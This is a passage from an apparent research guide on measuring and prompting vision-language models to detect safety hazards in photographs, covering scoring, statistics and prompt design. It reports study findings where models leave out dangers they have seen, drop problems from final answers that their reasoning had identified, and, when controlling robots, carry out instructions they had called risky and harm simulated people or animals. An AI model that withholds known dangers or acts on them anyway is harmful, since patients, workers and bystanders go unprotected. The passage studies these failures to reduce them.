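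The judge model also makes mistakes. In *Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety* (2026), a human annotator checked 200 answers that GPT-4o had graded for correct hazard identification and agreed with 91.0% of the verdicts. That is accurate enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but 18 disagreements in 200 could easily hide a difference of three or four points between two prompts. Errors in a consistent direction are worse. Yu and colleagues trained a small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on their hazard data. Its free-text answers then scored 10.4 points higher than before when GPT-4o judged them, but only 2.4 points higher when humans did. If a judge scores a certain style of answer too highly, any prompt that produces that style will seem to work.

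### When the expert's list is incomplete

A model that reports a real hazard the expert missed gets the same score as one that invents a hazard. Suppose the scaffold expert overlooked a ladder that is not tied at the top, and the model reports it instead of the imaginary gas cylinder in the earlier answer. The model still has 3 true positives and 1 false alarm, for a precision of 0.75. If the expert had listed the ladder, precision would be 4/4 and recall 4/6, or 0.67.

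Incomplete answer keys are common even for much simpler tasks. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) rechecks well-known image collections whose labels only had to mark certain kinds of objects. Correcting the labels reduced the share of missing objects by between 50% and 72%. In the disaster photographs that Giano and colleagues used, annotators had left visible things unlabeled, so accurate captions counted as false positives.

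Hazards are harder to list than objects because people disagree about what is dangerous enough to mention. Chaudhary and colleagues had a comparatively strong list, since 17 construction professionals discussed 16 photographs and identified 120 hazards. For *BD-HazardVLM*, one undergraduate labelled each image and two members of the team reviewed the labels. The paper therefore advises reading scores on matters such as severity as agreement with those labels, not with a single correct answer. Gaps in the list probably affect the scores of thorough prompts most, because these prompts produce the most reports beyond the obvious ones. A partial remedy is to show the unmatched reports to an expert who does not know which prompt produced them, and to correct the list before scoring.

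### Finding more, or answering "hazard" more readily

A prompt can raise recall by helping the model tell dangerous conditions from harmless ones, or by making it readier to call anything a hazard. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study human observers, separates these two effects. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an observer who has some amount of evidence in each case and reports a signal whenever that evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence in hazard cases and in harmless ones, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. The model needs a lot of evidence to report a hazard when c is positive and little when c is negative.

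Measuring this takes a count of harmless cases, which an open report does not supply: nobody can say how many hazards the model could have invented and did not. Yes/no questions solve the problem. Take 200 questions about scaffold photographs, of the form "Is the footing unsafe?", where the right answer is yes for 100 and no for the other 100. The hit rate H is the share of the real hazards to which the model answers yes. The false-alarm rate F is the share of the harmless cases to which it answers yes. (F is not one minus precision, which is a share of the model's reports.) Then

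d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. Here are two prompts on those 200 questions.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H (recall) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| z(H) | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| z(F) | −1.28 | −0.44 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Criterion c | +0.64 | −0.20 |
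| Precision | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| F1 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Prompt B finds 30 more hazards than prompt A and has a clearly better F1, but its d′ is the same. The model is no better at telling hazards from harmless conditions under B. It answers "hazard" more readily, which also produces 23 more false alarms. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) equates a d′ of 1.0 with 69% balanced accuracy (the average of the shares correct on yes cases and on no cases) and a d′ of 2.0 with 84%, so both prompts are mediocre. B may still be the better choice for an inspector who considers misses worse than false alarms.

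The same thing happens in real systems. For *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou rebuilt a VLM pipeline that judges from photographs whether buildings are safe after an earthquake. It marked 10 of 37 unsafe buildings as unsafe and raised no false alarms on the 28 safe ones, which gives a d′ of 1.52 and a c of +1.35, a strong bias against reporting hazards. Zhou then shifted the model's internal activity in a direction associated with fear in unrelated pictures. Recall rose from 27% to 76%, while c fell by 1.52 and d′ fell by 0.49. Recall alone would have suggested that the model had become much better at telling unsafe buildings from safe ones. The d′ values are rough because z(F) is infinite when there are no false alarms, so Zhou used a standard correction that adds half a case to the count. A single false alarm among the 28 would have lowered the starting d′ to about 1.2.

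Prompt wording can shift the criterion in a similar way. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether an AI had written a text, under prompts that stated different shares of AI texts. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where the models did not give nearly every text the same answer, while d′ shifted reliably in only 3. The task involved no images, but the result is a good reason to suspect a criterion shift first when a new hazard prompt raises recall.

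### Comparing two prompts on the same photographs

Suppose we run the bare prompt and the full prompt on a set of photographs with 100 listed hazards. Both prompts find 45 of them and both miss 35. The full prompt finds 15 that the bare prompt missed but misses 5 that the bare prompt found, so recall rises from 0.50 to 0.60. Recall doesn't show those five new misses, which are worth reading because one might be a serious hazard, such as a missing guardrail.

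Could the gain be luck? The 80 hazards on which the prompts agree have nothing to say about which is better. If neither prompt had an advantage, each of the remaining 20 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 15 to 5, in either direction, is

p = 2 × [C(20,0) + C(20,1) + … + C(20,5)] / 2²⁰ = 2 × 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.04

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k hazards out of 20. This is the exact McNemar test. The result falls just under the conventional limit of 0.05, and not by much: a split of 14 to 6 would give about 0.12. Pairing still helps a great deal. Someone who ignored it, and compared 50 out of 100 with 60 out of 100 as if they came from separate photographs, would get a p of about 0.16.

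The coin-toss argument assumes that the 20 hazards are independent, but hazards in the same photograph share lighting and camera angle, and mentioning one leaves less room in the answer for the others. If the bare prompt yields a short reply to one cluttered photograph, it may miss five hazards at once. If the 15 recovered hazards all came from three photographs and the 5 lost ones from a fourth, the count by photograph would be three against one, and the same test would give p ≈ 0.63. To guard against a related error, Yu and colleagues grouped still frames from household videos by video, so that one long recording would not count as many separate scenes. The equivalent for comparing prompts is to treat the photograph as the unit, for example by randomly resampling whole photographs many times and checking how often the full prompt still does better.

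## Why models leave out hazards they can see

In the scaffold photograph, an extension cable runs through a puddle. A model could leave this out of its report for different reasons. The cable may be so thin in the image the model receives that it looks like a crack in the paving. The model may detect both the cable and the water but not treat the combination as a danger. Or the user may have asked only whether everyone is wearing a hard hat, and the model answered only that question.

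The remedy depends on why the model left out the hazard. If the image has lost the relevant detail, a closer photograph can recover it, but rewording the prompt can't. If the model made a poor judgement, a prompt might correct it, for example by telling the model to look for cables near water. If the question was too narrow, a broader one is often enough.

### Finding out which failure occurred

In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) developed a series of tests for general-knowledge questions about pictures, such as where the insect in a photograph is native to. To check that the model recognizes the insect, they first require it to say yes to the true name and no to three wrong names, so a model that says yes to everything fails. If the model passes but answers the original question wrong, they repeat the question with the insect's name included. A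 correct answer then means the model had the fact but did not retrieve it from the picture alone.

A similar series would work for the cable:

1. Ask "Is there a cable in the puddle?", and ask the same about a hose, a rope and a plank. A model that fails here probably can't see the cable.
2. Ask "Is it safe to leave the cable where it is?", and repeat the question with a photograph in which the cable lies on dry ground. A model that sees the cable but calls both photographs safe has misjudged the danger.
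3. Give the open instruction, "What hazards do you see?" If the cable now appears in the report, but did not when the user asked about hard hats, the narrow task was to blame.

A model can also pass the first two tests but leave the cable out of its answer to the third. Direct questions reveal the hazard, so answering them correctly does not prove that the model would find the cable without help.

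### Too small to see

A VLM accepts only a limited number of image patches, or visual tokens. If the picture is too large for that limit, software shrinks it first. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, describe the size of an object by S, the number of tokens it spans on each side:

S = m × s / t

Here m is the object's side in pixels in the original picture, s is the factor by which the picture shrinks, and t is the side of one token in pixels.

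Suppose the scaffold photograph measures 4,000 by 3,000 pixels and the broken part of the paving slab is 60 pixels across. A model that accepts 2,500 tokens of 32 by 32 pixels can take in 2.56 million pixels, but the photograph has 12 million, so its width and height must each be scaled by 0.462. This gives S = 60 × 0.462 / 32 ≈ 0.87. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, the value of S at which a model found half of its targets ranged from below 0.3 to 1.28, so probably only some models would find the broken part at 0.87.

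Their remedy is to cut the original picture into overlapping parts and send each one separately, with S at 1.5 or more. Four overlapping quarters of the scaffold photograph would give the slab an S of about 1.7 and use about four times as many tokens. Cutting the picture this way significantly raised recall in five of ten combinations of model and data, in the best case from 0.62 to 0.90. The parts must not be at a smaller scale than the whole picture was. One popular method rescales the picture before cutting it, which lowered GPT-5.4's recall on a small drawing from 1.00 to 0.75.

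A model can also miss things because it has too much to search at once. When Shi and colleagues combined eight parts of a drawing into one image without shrinking the symbols, GPT-5.6's recall fell from 0.77 to 0.47. This is a reason to divide a picture of a crowded building site into parts and use the open instruction for each one. Asking separate questions about hard hats and guardrails would instead create narrow tasks.

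Most of the targets were symbols on drawings, and the model received an example of what to look for. An inspector can't supply an example of every hazard, so hazards may well need a larger S.

### Seen, but judged safe

A harmless picture and a harmless question can be dangerous together, as when a user asks "Can I cross now?" about a photograph of a pedestrian crossing where the light is red. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, built a benchmark called SSU-Bench from such combinations. In 60 pairs, the request stays the same and the two pictures differ only in one small edited region, where a traffic light turns red, a helmet gains a crack or a detergent pod appears on a child's saucer. The model must answer Yes if the picture and the request are safe together and No if not. In another 57 pairs, the picture stays the same and one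 word of the request changes, such as "behind" to "beyond" in a question about standing near a railing at a cliff edge.

Each pair of pictures also has a perception question, such as "Is the traffic light red?" If a model labels the unsafe picture as safe but answers this question correctly, it detected the hazard but misjudged the danger.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Total |
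|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe pictures judged safe, out of 60 | 24 | 39 | 15 | 78 |
| Of these, perception question right for the unsafe picture | 19 | 30 | 12 | 61 |
| Of these, perception question right for both pictures | 17 | 28 | 9 | 54 |

The models had seen the hazard in 61 of the 78 cases where they left it out. The last row is a stricter test, because a model that tends to answer yes would get the red light right by luck but the green one wrong. By that test, the models had seen the hazard in 54 of the 78 cases (69%). Newer models behaved similarly. Gemma-4-26B had seen 25 of the 32 hazards it left out, and Muse-Glimmer-30B had seen 22 of 24.

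### Where the hazard drops out

The two pictures in a pair differ so little that the researchers could compare the model's internal numbers position by position. Their main tool was activation patching. They run the model on the unsafe picture, and at one layer of the network they replace the numbers at some positions with those from the safe picture. Then they let the run continue. If the verdict moves towards "safe", those positions carried it at that layer. They measure the move as

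recovery = (P_patched − P_unsafe) / (P_safe − P_unsafe)

where each P is the probability that the model gives to the answer "safe". If this probability is 0.10 for the unsafe picture, 0.90 for the safe one and 0.70 after patching, recovery is 0.75.

In early layers, the information that determined the verdict was in the edited part of the picture. In middle layers, it was in the text after the picture. This text, made up of the user's request and a few formatting tokens, is the same for both pictures, so its internal numbers can differ only because of information from the image. The verdict reached the last token of the input, which determines the answer, about 54% to 70% of the way through the network, depending on the model.

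When a model saw a hazard but didn't report it, the signal in the edited region was as strong as in the pairs that the model judged correctly. But in the text after the picture, the signal moved only 9–20% as far towards "unsafe" as it did in those pairs. With the perception question, the figure for the same pictures was 75–85%. The signal therefore weakened between the picture and the text that follows it, and how much it weakened depended on the question.

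This suggests that prompts might help, since a prompt can change the question. But the perception question names the hazard, which an inspector can't do in advance. It also comes after the picture, whereas the safety instruction came before it. These models process each word using only what precedes it, so they processed the safety instruction without any information from the image. Placing that instruction after the picture might lead them to report some of the hazards they would otherwise leave out.

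Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues repaired the models directly instead. For each visual token, they calculated how far it would push the text after the picture towards "unsafe" if the model attended to that token alone. They then multiplied the attention to the top 10% of these tokens by 32. On pairs that they had not used to choose these settings, the boost recovered 32 of 59 hazards that the models had seen but missed. (They left out 2 of the 61 because the model had also called the safe picture unsafe.)

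Simpler methods recovered at most 18, and one of them only shifted the models' threshold for answering "unsafe". The boost also increased the number of pairs with both verdicts right from 66 to 93 of 180, against at most 78 for the simpler methods, so it did more than make the models more likely to answer "unsafe". The boost requires access to a model's attention weights, which users of commercial services don't have. The benchmark is also small, and its edited pictures come from image generators. Its verdicts are all yes or no, so it doesn't measure how often a model would leave out a hazard while writing a full report.

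Lee, Janizek and Hong (2026), in *Closing the Perception–Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions*, trained a VLM to write chest CT reports and a separate small network to detect 18 kinds of finding from the VLM's visual tokens. The reports reached a macro-F1 of 0.39, and the network reached 0.60. For one scan, the network detected four findings, including lung nodules, while the report described a normal examination. When the researchers made the network flag each finding only as often as the reports did, its score fell to 0.48, so more than half of the difference in scores came from how rarely the reports mentioned anything abnormal.

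The gap closed when the VLM was retrained to answer yes or no for every finding before writing the report, with a heavier penalty for missed findings. Without that penalty, the yes/no answers raised precision but lowered recall.

### How often each failure occurs

Other researchers have sorted VLMs' mistakes by cause, with conflicting results. *RiskCueBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict danger from the early part of a video, describes a manual check of 336 wrong predictions by Gemini, the best model tested. Gemini had missed or misread something visible, such as a vehicle entering the road, in 57.1% of them, and had drawn the wrong conclusion from adequate observations in 19.3%. Some predictions contained both errors. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which despite its name is not the simulated-home benchmark described earlier, reports that GPT-5.1 left out the relevant objects in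 48.0% of cases with minor risks, and Qwen3-VL-30B did so in 65.5%. Qwen3-VL-30B made more reasoning errors in scenes with a fatal danger.

These figures seem to contradict SSU-Bench, where the models had seen most of the hazards they left out. The pictures probably explain the difference. The edited region in SSU-Bench covered a median of 46.5 tokens for Qwen2.5-VL, or about 7 on each side, far above the 1.5 that Shi and colleagues recommend. Hazards of that size are easy to see, so most of the remaining errors come from judgement. A moving car or a minor household risk is easier to overlook.

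When a scene is clearly visible, models seem to be worse at judging its safety than at describing it. On *EgoSafe* (2026), a benchmark of first-person scenes filmed on phones, GPT-5 scored 85.4 for its descriptions, close to the human score of 88.7. For reasoning about safety, GPT-5 scored 74.6 and humans scored 89.9.

A model's judgement can also vary between attempts. *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 36 models would warn of everyday risks unprompted. Top models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 71% of the image sequences right, missed 45–55% of the risks in repeated trials. The researchers blame unstable reasoning more than missing knowledge. Missing a hazard in one answer is therefore weak evidence that a model can't recognise it.

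### Asked about something else

In a psychology experiment, people counting the passes in a basketball video often failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. In a later study, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for lung nodules did not report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added to it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tests whether a narrow task makes AI models leave out dangers in the same way.

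Shin defines the gap separately for each model and each item:

gap = R_open − R_task

R_open is 1 if the model reports a danger under an open instruction and 0 if it does not. R_task is the same for the narrow task. A model's gap is the average of R_open − R_task over the dangers with R_open = 1. If a model reports 8 of 10 dangers under the open instruction, and 2 of those 8 under the narrow task, its gap is 6/8, or 0.75. The two dangers it didn't report under the open instruction don't count, because the model may be unable to detect them.

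In the first experiment, Shin combined eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight life-threatening findings, such as a tension pneumothorax (trapped air that collapses a lung and can stop the heart), to make 64 short written radiology cases. Each model received every case three times, each time with a different instruction. One asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, another told the model to report only the nodule, and the third asked for all clinically significant findings.

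With the last of these, the four models reported the dangerous finding almost every time. They never reported it when told to mention nothing else. Asking for a detailed work-up reduced the report rate to between 0.08 and 0.53, even though that request didn't forbid reporting the finding.

In the second experiment, Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc in different positions on 12 chest images and asked the models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw.

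| Model | Dangerous finding reported, nodule work-up | Star reported, counting ribs | Star reported, open instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

GPT-4o reported the star in nearly every image when given an open instruction, but in none when asked to count ribs. The open instruction hinted at the star by asking for "anything unexpected or artificial". GPT-4o also reported an artificial object in 36% of the images that had none. A plainer request such as "Describe this image" might have produced fewer reports of the star, and so a smaller gap between the two instructions.

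Shin took 24 of the text cases and added zero to three questions about the nodule to a neutral request for a report. With no questions, the models reported every dangerous finding, but a single question reduced the rate almost to zero. More questions did not lower it further. With three, Claude Haiku 4.5 was back at 0.88, while the OpenAI models stayed at zero. The answers to a single question were also the shortest, averaging 189 characters, against 1,770 for the open request. Shin concludes that the reporting rate depends on how much the model sets out to cover. Answer length can't be the whole explanation, because the OpenAI models' answers also grew longer without mentioning the danger.

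The effect was weaker when the danger was more striking. In 36 driving cases, Shin asked models for the status of the vehicle ahead when there was also a hazard, such as a child entering the road. The models still reported the hazard in 58–97% of cases.

### Differences between the leading models

Shin also gave 24 of the radiology cases to the flagship models of three companies. GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83–96%, and wrote in one answer that it "can't ethically ignore" the finding "despite the nodule-only request". Shin then told Opus 4.8 that any mention of other findings or safety caveats would count as a failure, and it still reported the dangerous finding in 96% of cases.

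Model size does not explain the pattern, since GPT-4o left out as much as the much smaller GPT-4o mini. Shin suggests that companies differ in how strongly they train their models to follow instructions and to report dangers, but outsiders can't check this. The GPT-5 result for the work-up instruction is based on only nine cases, because in many others the model used all its allowed tokens on reasoning and returned nothing. All three companies have since released newer models.

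Most of this evidence comes from text prompts that state the dangerous finding in plain words. The image experiment used stars and discs rather than clinical findings, and two of its 12 pictures turned out not to be X-rays. Removing those two and the duplicates did not change the direction of any result. In a small trial with real X-rays, one model mentioned an enlarged heart when given an open instruction and left it out when asked to count ribs, but the judges disagreed too often for Shin to calculate a rate.

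The judges were all language models, and in the main experiments they read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. When Shin later repeated the work-up requests and had the judges read full answers, the OpenAI models reported the danger in about 20% of cases, up from 8–9% in the first run. They still usually left out the danger, but the exact rates are not very reliable.

### Is the model just obeying?

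Shin argues that the instruction to discuss the nodule does not explain away a model's omission, even if the model did its job by following it. In the experiments with people, viewers also miss the gorilla because they were told to count passes.

That reply is only partly convincing. Viewers who miss the gorilla would usually mention it if they had noticed it. In the text experiments, the dangerous finding was stated in the models' input, and they may have left it out only because nobody asked for it. Where users told the models to mention nothing else, the objection seems right, because a report rate of zero is what those users asked for.

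The detailed work-up is harder to excuse, because a doctor who described the nodule at length but didn't mention a collapsed lung could hardly defend the omission by saying that nobody had asked. Opus 4.8 could follow its instructions by discussing the nodule and still mention the danger, and the reason for leaving it out makes no difference to the patient.

If the objection is right and the instruction causes the omission, a better instruction should fix it, and in Shin's text cases it nearly always did. Having a second model review the first one's report also recovered the missing findings. The scaffold prompt includes the sentence "Report any other danger as well", which extends the task beyond the listed criteria. Without such a sentence, a list of five criteria could narrow the task to those five.

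### Problems that models notice only when asked

The same pattern appears with real photographs and more ordinary requests. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 654 tasks that look reasonable but don't fit the picture. The user might ask about a frying pan that isn't there, or request something that the scene makes impossible or risky. OpenAI's o3 pointed out the problem in 31% of cases and GPT-4o in 35%. When the researchers asked about the problem directly, for example "Is the referenced entity in the task actually present in the scene?", o3 was right in 83% of cases and GPT-4o in 65%.

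The comparison makes the direct questions look somewhat more effective than they are. They allow only yes or no, and because every task had a flaw, the right answer was the same for every task of a given type. A model that tends to say no would do very well on missing objects and terribly on contradictions, where the right answer is always yes. InternVL2.5-8B scored 92% on missing objects and 3% on contradictions. Such a tendency can't explain the results for o3, which scored at least 75% on all four types of problem.

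Some models identified the problem in their reasoning but left it out of their final answer. Yan and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning followed by a separate final answer. GPT-4o's reasoning identified the problem in 41% of cases, but its final answer did so in only 18%. An inspector who reads only the final list of hazards could therefore miss one that the model mentioned in its reasoning.

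A system message that described the model as cautious and told it to put correctness before compliance raised the scores of o3 and GPT-4o by about 15 percentage points. Requiring the model to ask the user a clarifying question first had a much larger effect, with o3 reaching 95% and GPT-4o 96%. Merely allowing a question did little for o3, which asked one in only 14% of cases. These scores count how many questions were relevant to the hidden problem. Every task contained a problem, so they don't measure how often the same prompts would make a model object to a good request.

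### Judging a task risky and then doing it

A model that controls a robot has to detect hazards while doing another task. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve current VLMs in 91 simulated household scenes where following the instruction would cause harm. In one scene, the instruction is to close a microwave, but a cat is sitting in the path of the door. GPT-6 Astra answered yes when asked whether this would be risky. When it controlled the robot, it planned to keep clear of the cat, but it closed the door and hit the cat.

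The researchers tested each model on the same scenes and instructions in two ways. In one, the model only had to say whether following the instruction would pose a safety risk. In the other, it controlled the robot and could refuse. Ten of the twelve models called more than 87% of the instructions risky, but only two refused more than 70% of them for safety reasons. The table shows seven of the models.

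| Model | Called risky when asked | Refused when acting | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 31.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

In the remaining episodes, the robot failed at the task. Qwen3-VL-235B caused little harm because it failed 94% of the time. The first column should also be read with some caution because it covers only dangerous instructions, so a model that called everything risky would score 100%.

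Chang and colleagues had each model write a short thought after its actions, and used these thoughts to sort the 1,224 harmful episodes by cause. In 48.7%, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard. In 26.2%, it mentioned them but showed no sign of recognizing a danger, as when it planned to set an object "just left of the baby". In 16.3%, it noticed a danger and went ahead anyway, and in only 8.7%, it misperceived the victim or the hazard. A model may have seen a victim or hazard that it didn't mention, and most of the models called the same scenes risky when asked, so failure to see them is unlikely to be the main cause.

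Driving models can have a similar problem. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) describes models whose internal representations encode the hazard but whose planned route and speed hardly change in response.

The wording of the instruction also made a difference. The robots caused harm in 49.7% of episodes when only the picture revealed the danger, as with "turn on the stove", and in 25.2% when the words alone revealed it. Poisoning was the worst category, with harm in 61.1% of episodes. A typical poisoning task was to put a closed medicine bottle, which looks much less alarming than a knife, within a baby's reach.

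The original system prompt did not mention safety. Adding a reminder that the people, babies and animals in the images are living beings raised refusals from 27.3% to 36.6% and lowered harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. In a separate comparison, asking the models to write brief reasoning before they acted made almost no difference: harm occurred in 41.0% of episodes with the reasoning and 39.5% without it.

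## Listing safety criteria in the prompt

Part C of the scaffold prompt lists five things to check: guardrails, loose objects, footing, cables and protective equipment. Without such a list, the model has to interpret the word "hazard" itself, and it might report the cable in the puddle but omit the broken paving slab as ordinary wear. By writing "firm footing" in the prompt, the user specifies that poor footing counts as a hazard.

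The list also gives the model items to check one by one. If footing is on the list, a model that works through every item will write something about it. This turns part of the open search into a series of direct questions, which models often answer correctly even about hazards they would otherwise leave out. A model that has found three hazards is also less likely to stop there if the prompt lists two items it hasn't mentioned yet.

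Nobody seems to have measured these effects separately. A list of criteria may also just make a model more likely to report hazards, which would cause more false alarms.

### Categories, rules and whole guidelines

Criteria differ in how much they leave to the model. With a hazard category such as "electrical", the model must work out what in the picture belongs under it. A concrete rule describes a condition that the scene either meets or doesn't. *General Hazard Detection* (Ng, Lim and colleagues, 2026) takes most of its workplace rules from US regulations, including this one for scaffolds: "Guardrail systems shall be installed along all open sides and ends of platforms." A model can compare that sentence directly with the top platform in the scaffold photograph. Other rules are harder to check in a photograph. One in the same set requires the top rail to be 38 to 45 inches (0.97 to 1.2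 metres) above the platform, which few photographs allow anyone to measure.

An inspector may instead have a language model turn a whole safety guideline into a prompt. *Using Vision Language Models for Safety Hazard Identification in Construction* (Adil, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which GPT-4-turbo reads the guideline and writes the prompt. A VLM then receives this prompt with each photograph and returns a list of hazards, each with a severity rating, an explanation and a suggested remedy. If the guideline changes, the user can generate a new prompt without retraining anything.

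Adil and colleagues used a short guideline, a table of ten hazards with conditions to look for, such as "exposed electrical cables" under electrocution. They ran ten models on 1,100 photographs, all with the generated prompt, so the results show how the models rank but not whether the list helped. GPT-4-turbo drafted the answer key with the same prompt and a human expert then corrected it, so the key would include a danger outside the ten categories only if the expert added it.

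Some of the errors seem to come from the list. For one photograph, Llama 3.2 reported six hazards, all of them false. They included "unhygienic conditions", a phrase that appears in the guideline, and unsecured excavations, ladders and scaffolding, which the guideline names as things that may be badly secured. The model may have copied items from the prompt instead of checking them against the picture, but this is a guess, because there was no run without the list.

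### The energy wheel

Chaudhary and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that categories raise recall, because they compared prompts with and without a list. Their energy wheel, a chart of energy sources, covers gravity, motion, mechanical, electrical, pressure, temperature, chemical, biological, radiation and sound. It derives from Haddon's 1973 theory, which treats every hazard as a source of energy that can injure someone when released. In several earlier studies, workers who used the wheel recognised considerably more hazards.

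In the scaffold photograph, "gravity" covers the missing guardrail, the loose bricks and the bad footing, and "electrical" covers the cable. The missing hard hat is harder to classify because it is a missing protection, not a source of energy.

The researchers gave five models the photographs from American building sites in which experts had identified 120 hazards. Each model worked under three conditions:

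1. **Bare prompt.** The model received only the instruction to identify all potential hazards.
2. **Categories.** The model first received the wheel and a table with examples for each energy source, such as power lines under "electrical" and welding fumes under "chemical".
3. **Categories, examples and steps.** The model also received some accident statistics, three photographs with the hazards already labelled, and an instruction to describe the workers, equipment and materials before naming hazards.

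| Model | Recall, bare | Recall, categories | Recall, all additions | Precision, bare | Precision, categories | Precision, all additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| o3 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
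| Mean | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

When the prompt listed the categories, every model found far more hazards, and mean recall doubled. Precision also rose, which is surprising because a prompt that only makes a model report more hazards normally lowers precision.

A rough calculation shows what the answers must have looked like. The average photograph contained 7.5 hazards. A recall of 0.32 therefore means about 2.4 correct reports per photograph, and a precision of 0.32 means that the model made about 7.7 reports to get them. The same arithmetic gives about 5.0 correct reports out of 10.6 with the categories, and 5.7 out of 10.4 with all the additions. The number of correct reports doubled while the number of false alarms stayed near five. (These are averages of ratios, so the counts are only approximate.)

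The models might have become better at recognising danger, but they might also have learned what the experts counted as a hazard. The experts' labels include pressurised piping and welding fumes, and the table that came with the wheel gives "pressure piping" and "welding fumes" as examples. If a model with the bare prompt reported things the experts didn't consider worth listing, the table would have steered it towards things they did. An inspector who shares the experts' criteria wants this, but the gain would probably be smaller if the labels came from people who categorise hazards differently.

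### What the comparison can't separate

Chaudhary and colleagues call the second condition "few-shot", which normally means that the prompt contains a few solved examples. Their prompt had no solved photographs, only the wheel and the table, so comparing the first condition with the second is a fairly clean test of adding a category list. However, the table also gave dozens of specific dangers, and a list of ten bare words might have less effect.

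The last condition is much harder to interpret because it added several things at once. The labelled photographs alone showed the models how many hazards the experts usually listed and how they phrased them. These three examples came from the original 16 photographs, which left only 13 for the test, so the means for this condition come from a slightly different set of photographs.

The extra gain from the other additions is also uncertain. Mean F1 rose by 0.22 when the researchers added the categories (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32), and by a further 0.10 with the other additions (interval 0.001 to 0.197). The effect also differed between models. Claude 3 Opus found many more hazards with the additions. GPT-4o found hardly any more but made far fewer false reports, and o3 barely changed.

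These tests treat the five models as the sample. They suggest that another model of the same generation would probably benefit, but they can't show that the gain would hold for other photographs, because all five were tested on the same few. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. A current model may already report pressure and chemical hazards without a chart, in which case a list of categories would add less.

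### One sentence about when a rule applies

Ng and colleagues tested the instructions that surround a list of rules. Their dataset, CompliVision, contains 3,006 photographs of traffic, building sites and warehouses. The model answers five separate queries about each photograph. Each query lists two to ten rules on one subject, such as ladders or cranes, and the model must answer "Complied", "Violated" or "Not Applicable".

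The researchers tried ten prompts on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023. The rules were the same in every prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether rules are better than no rules. The table uses the researchers' labels for the prompts, with T for task, C for classification and E for explanation.

| Prompt | Change | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Asks for one of the three answers | 0.206 | 0.307 |
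| T2 | Rewords T1, with the three answers in a separate sentence | 0.279 | 0.391 |
| T3 | T2 with "against the rule set" for "according to the rule set" | 0.340 | 0.465 |
| T4 | T3 with "Analyze" for "Classify" | 0.379 | 0.498 |
| C1 | T4 with the answer in JSON | 0.410 | 0.447 |
| C2 | C1 plus an explanation of when a rule set applies | 0.544 | 0.638 |
| C3 | C2 plus a confidence score | 0.555 | 0.653 |
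| C4 | C3 plus "Think step-by-step" | 0.566 | 0.665 |
| E1 | C4 plus a request to explain the answer | 0.566 | 0.651 |
| E2 | C1 plus a request to explain the answer | 0.472 | 0.528 |

The biggest step is from C1 to C2. Both prompts offer "Not Applicable" as an answer, but only C2 includes instructions for when to use it. Under C2, the model should choose between "Complied" and "Violated" if the rules clearly apply to the scene, and answer "Not Applicable" otherwise.

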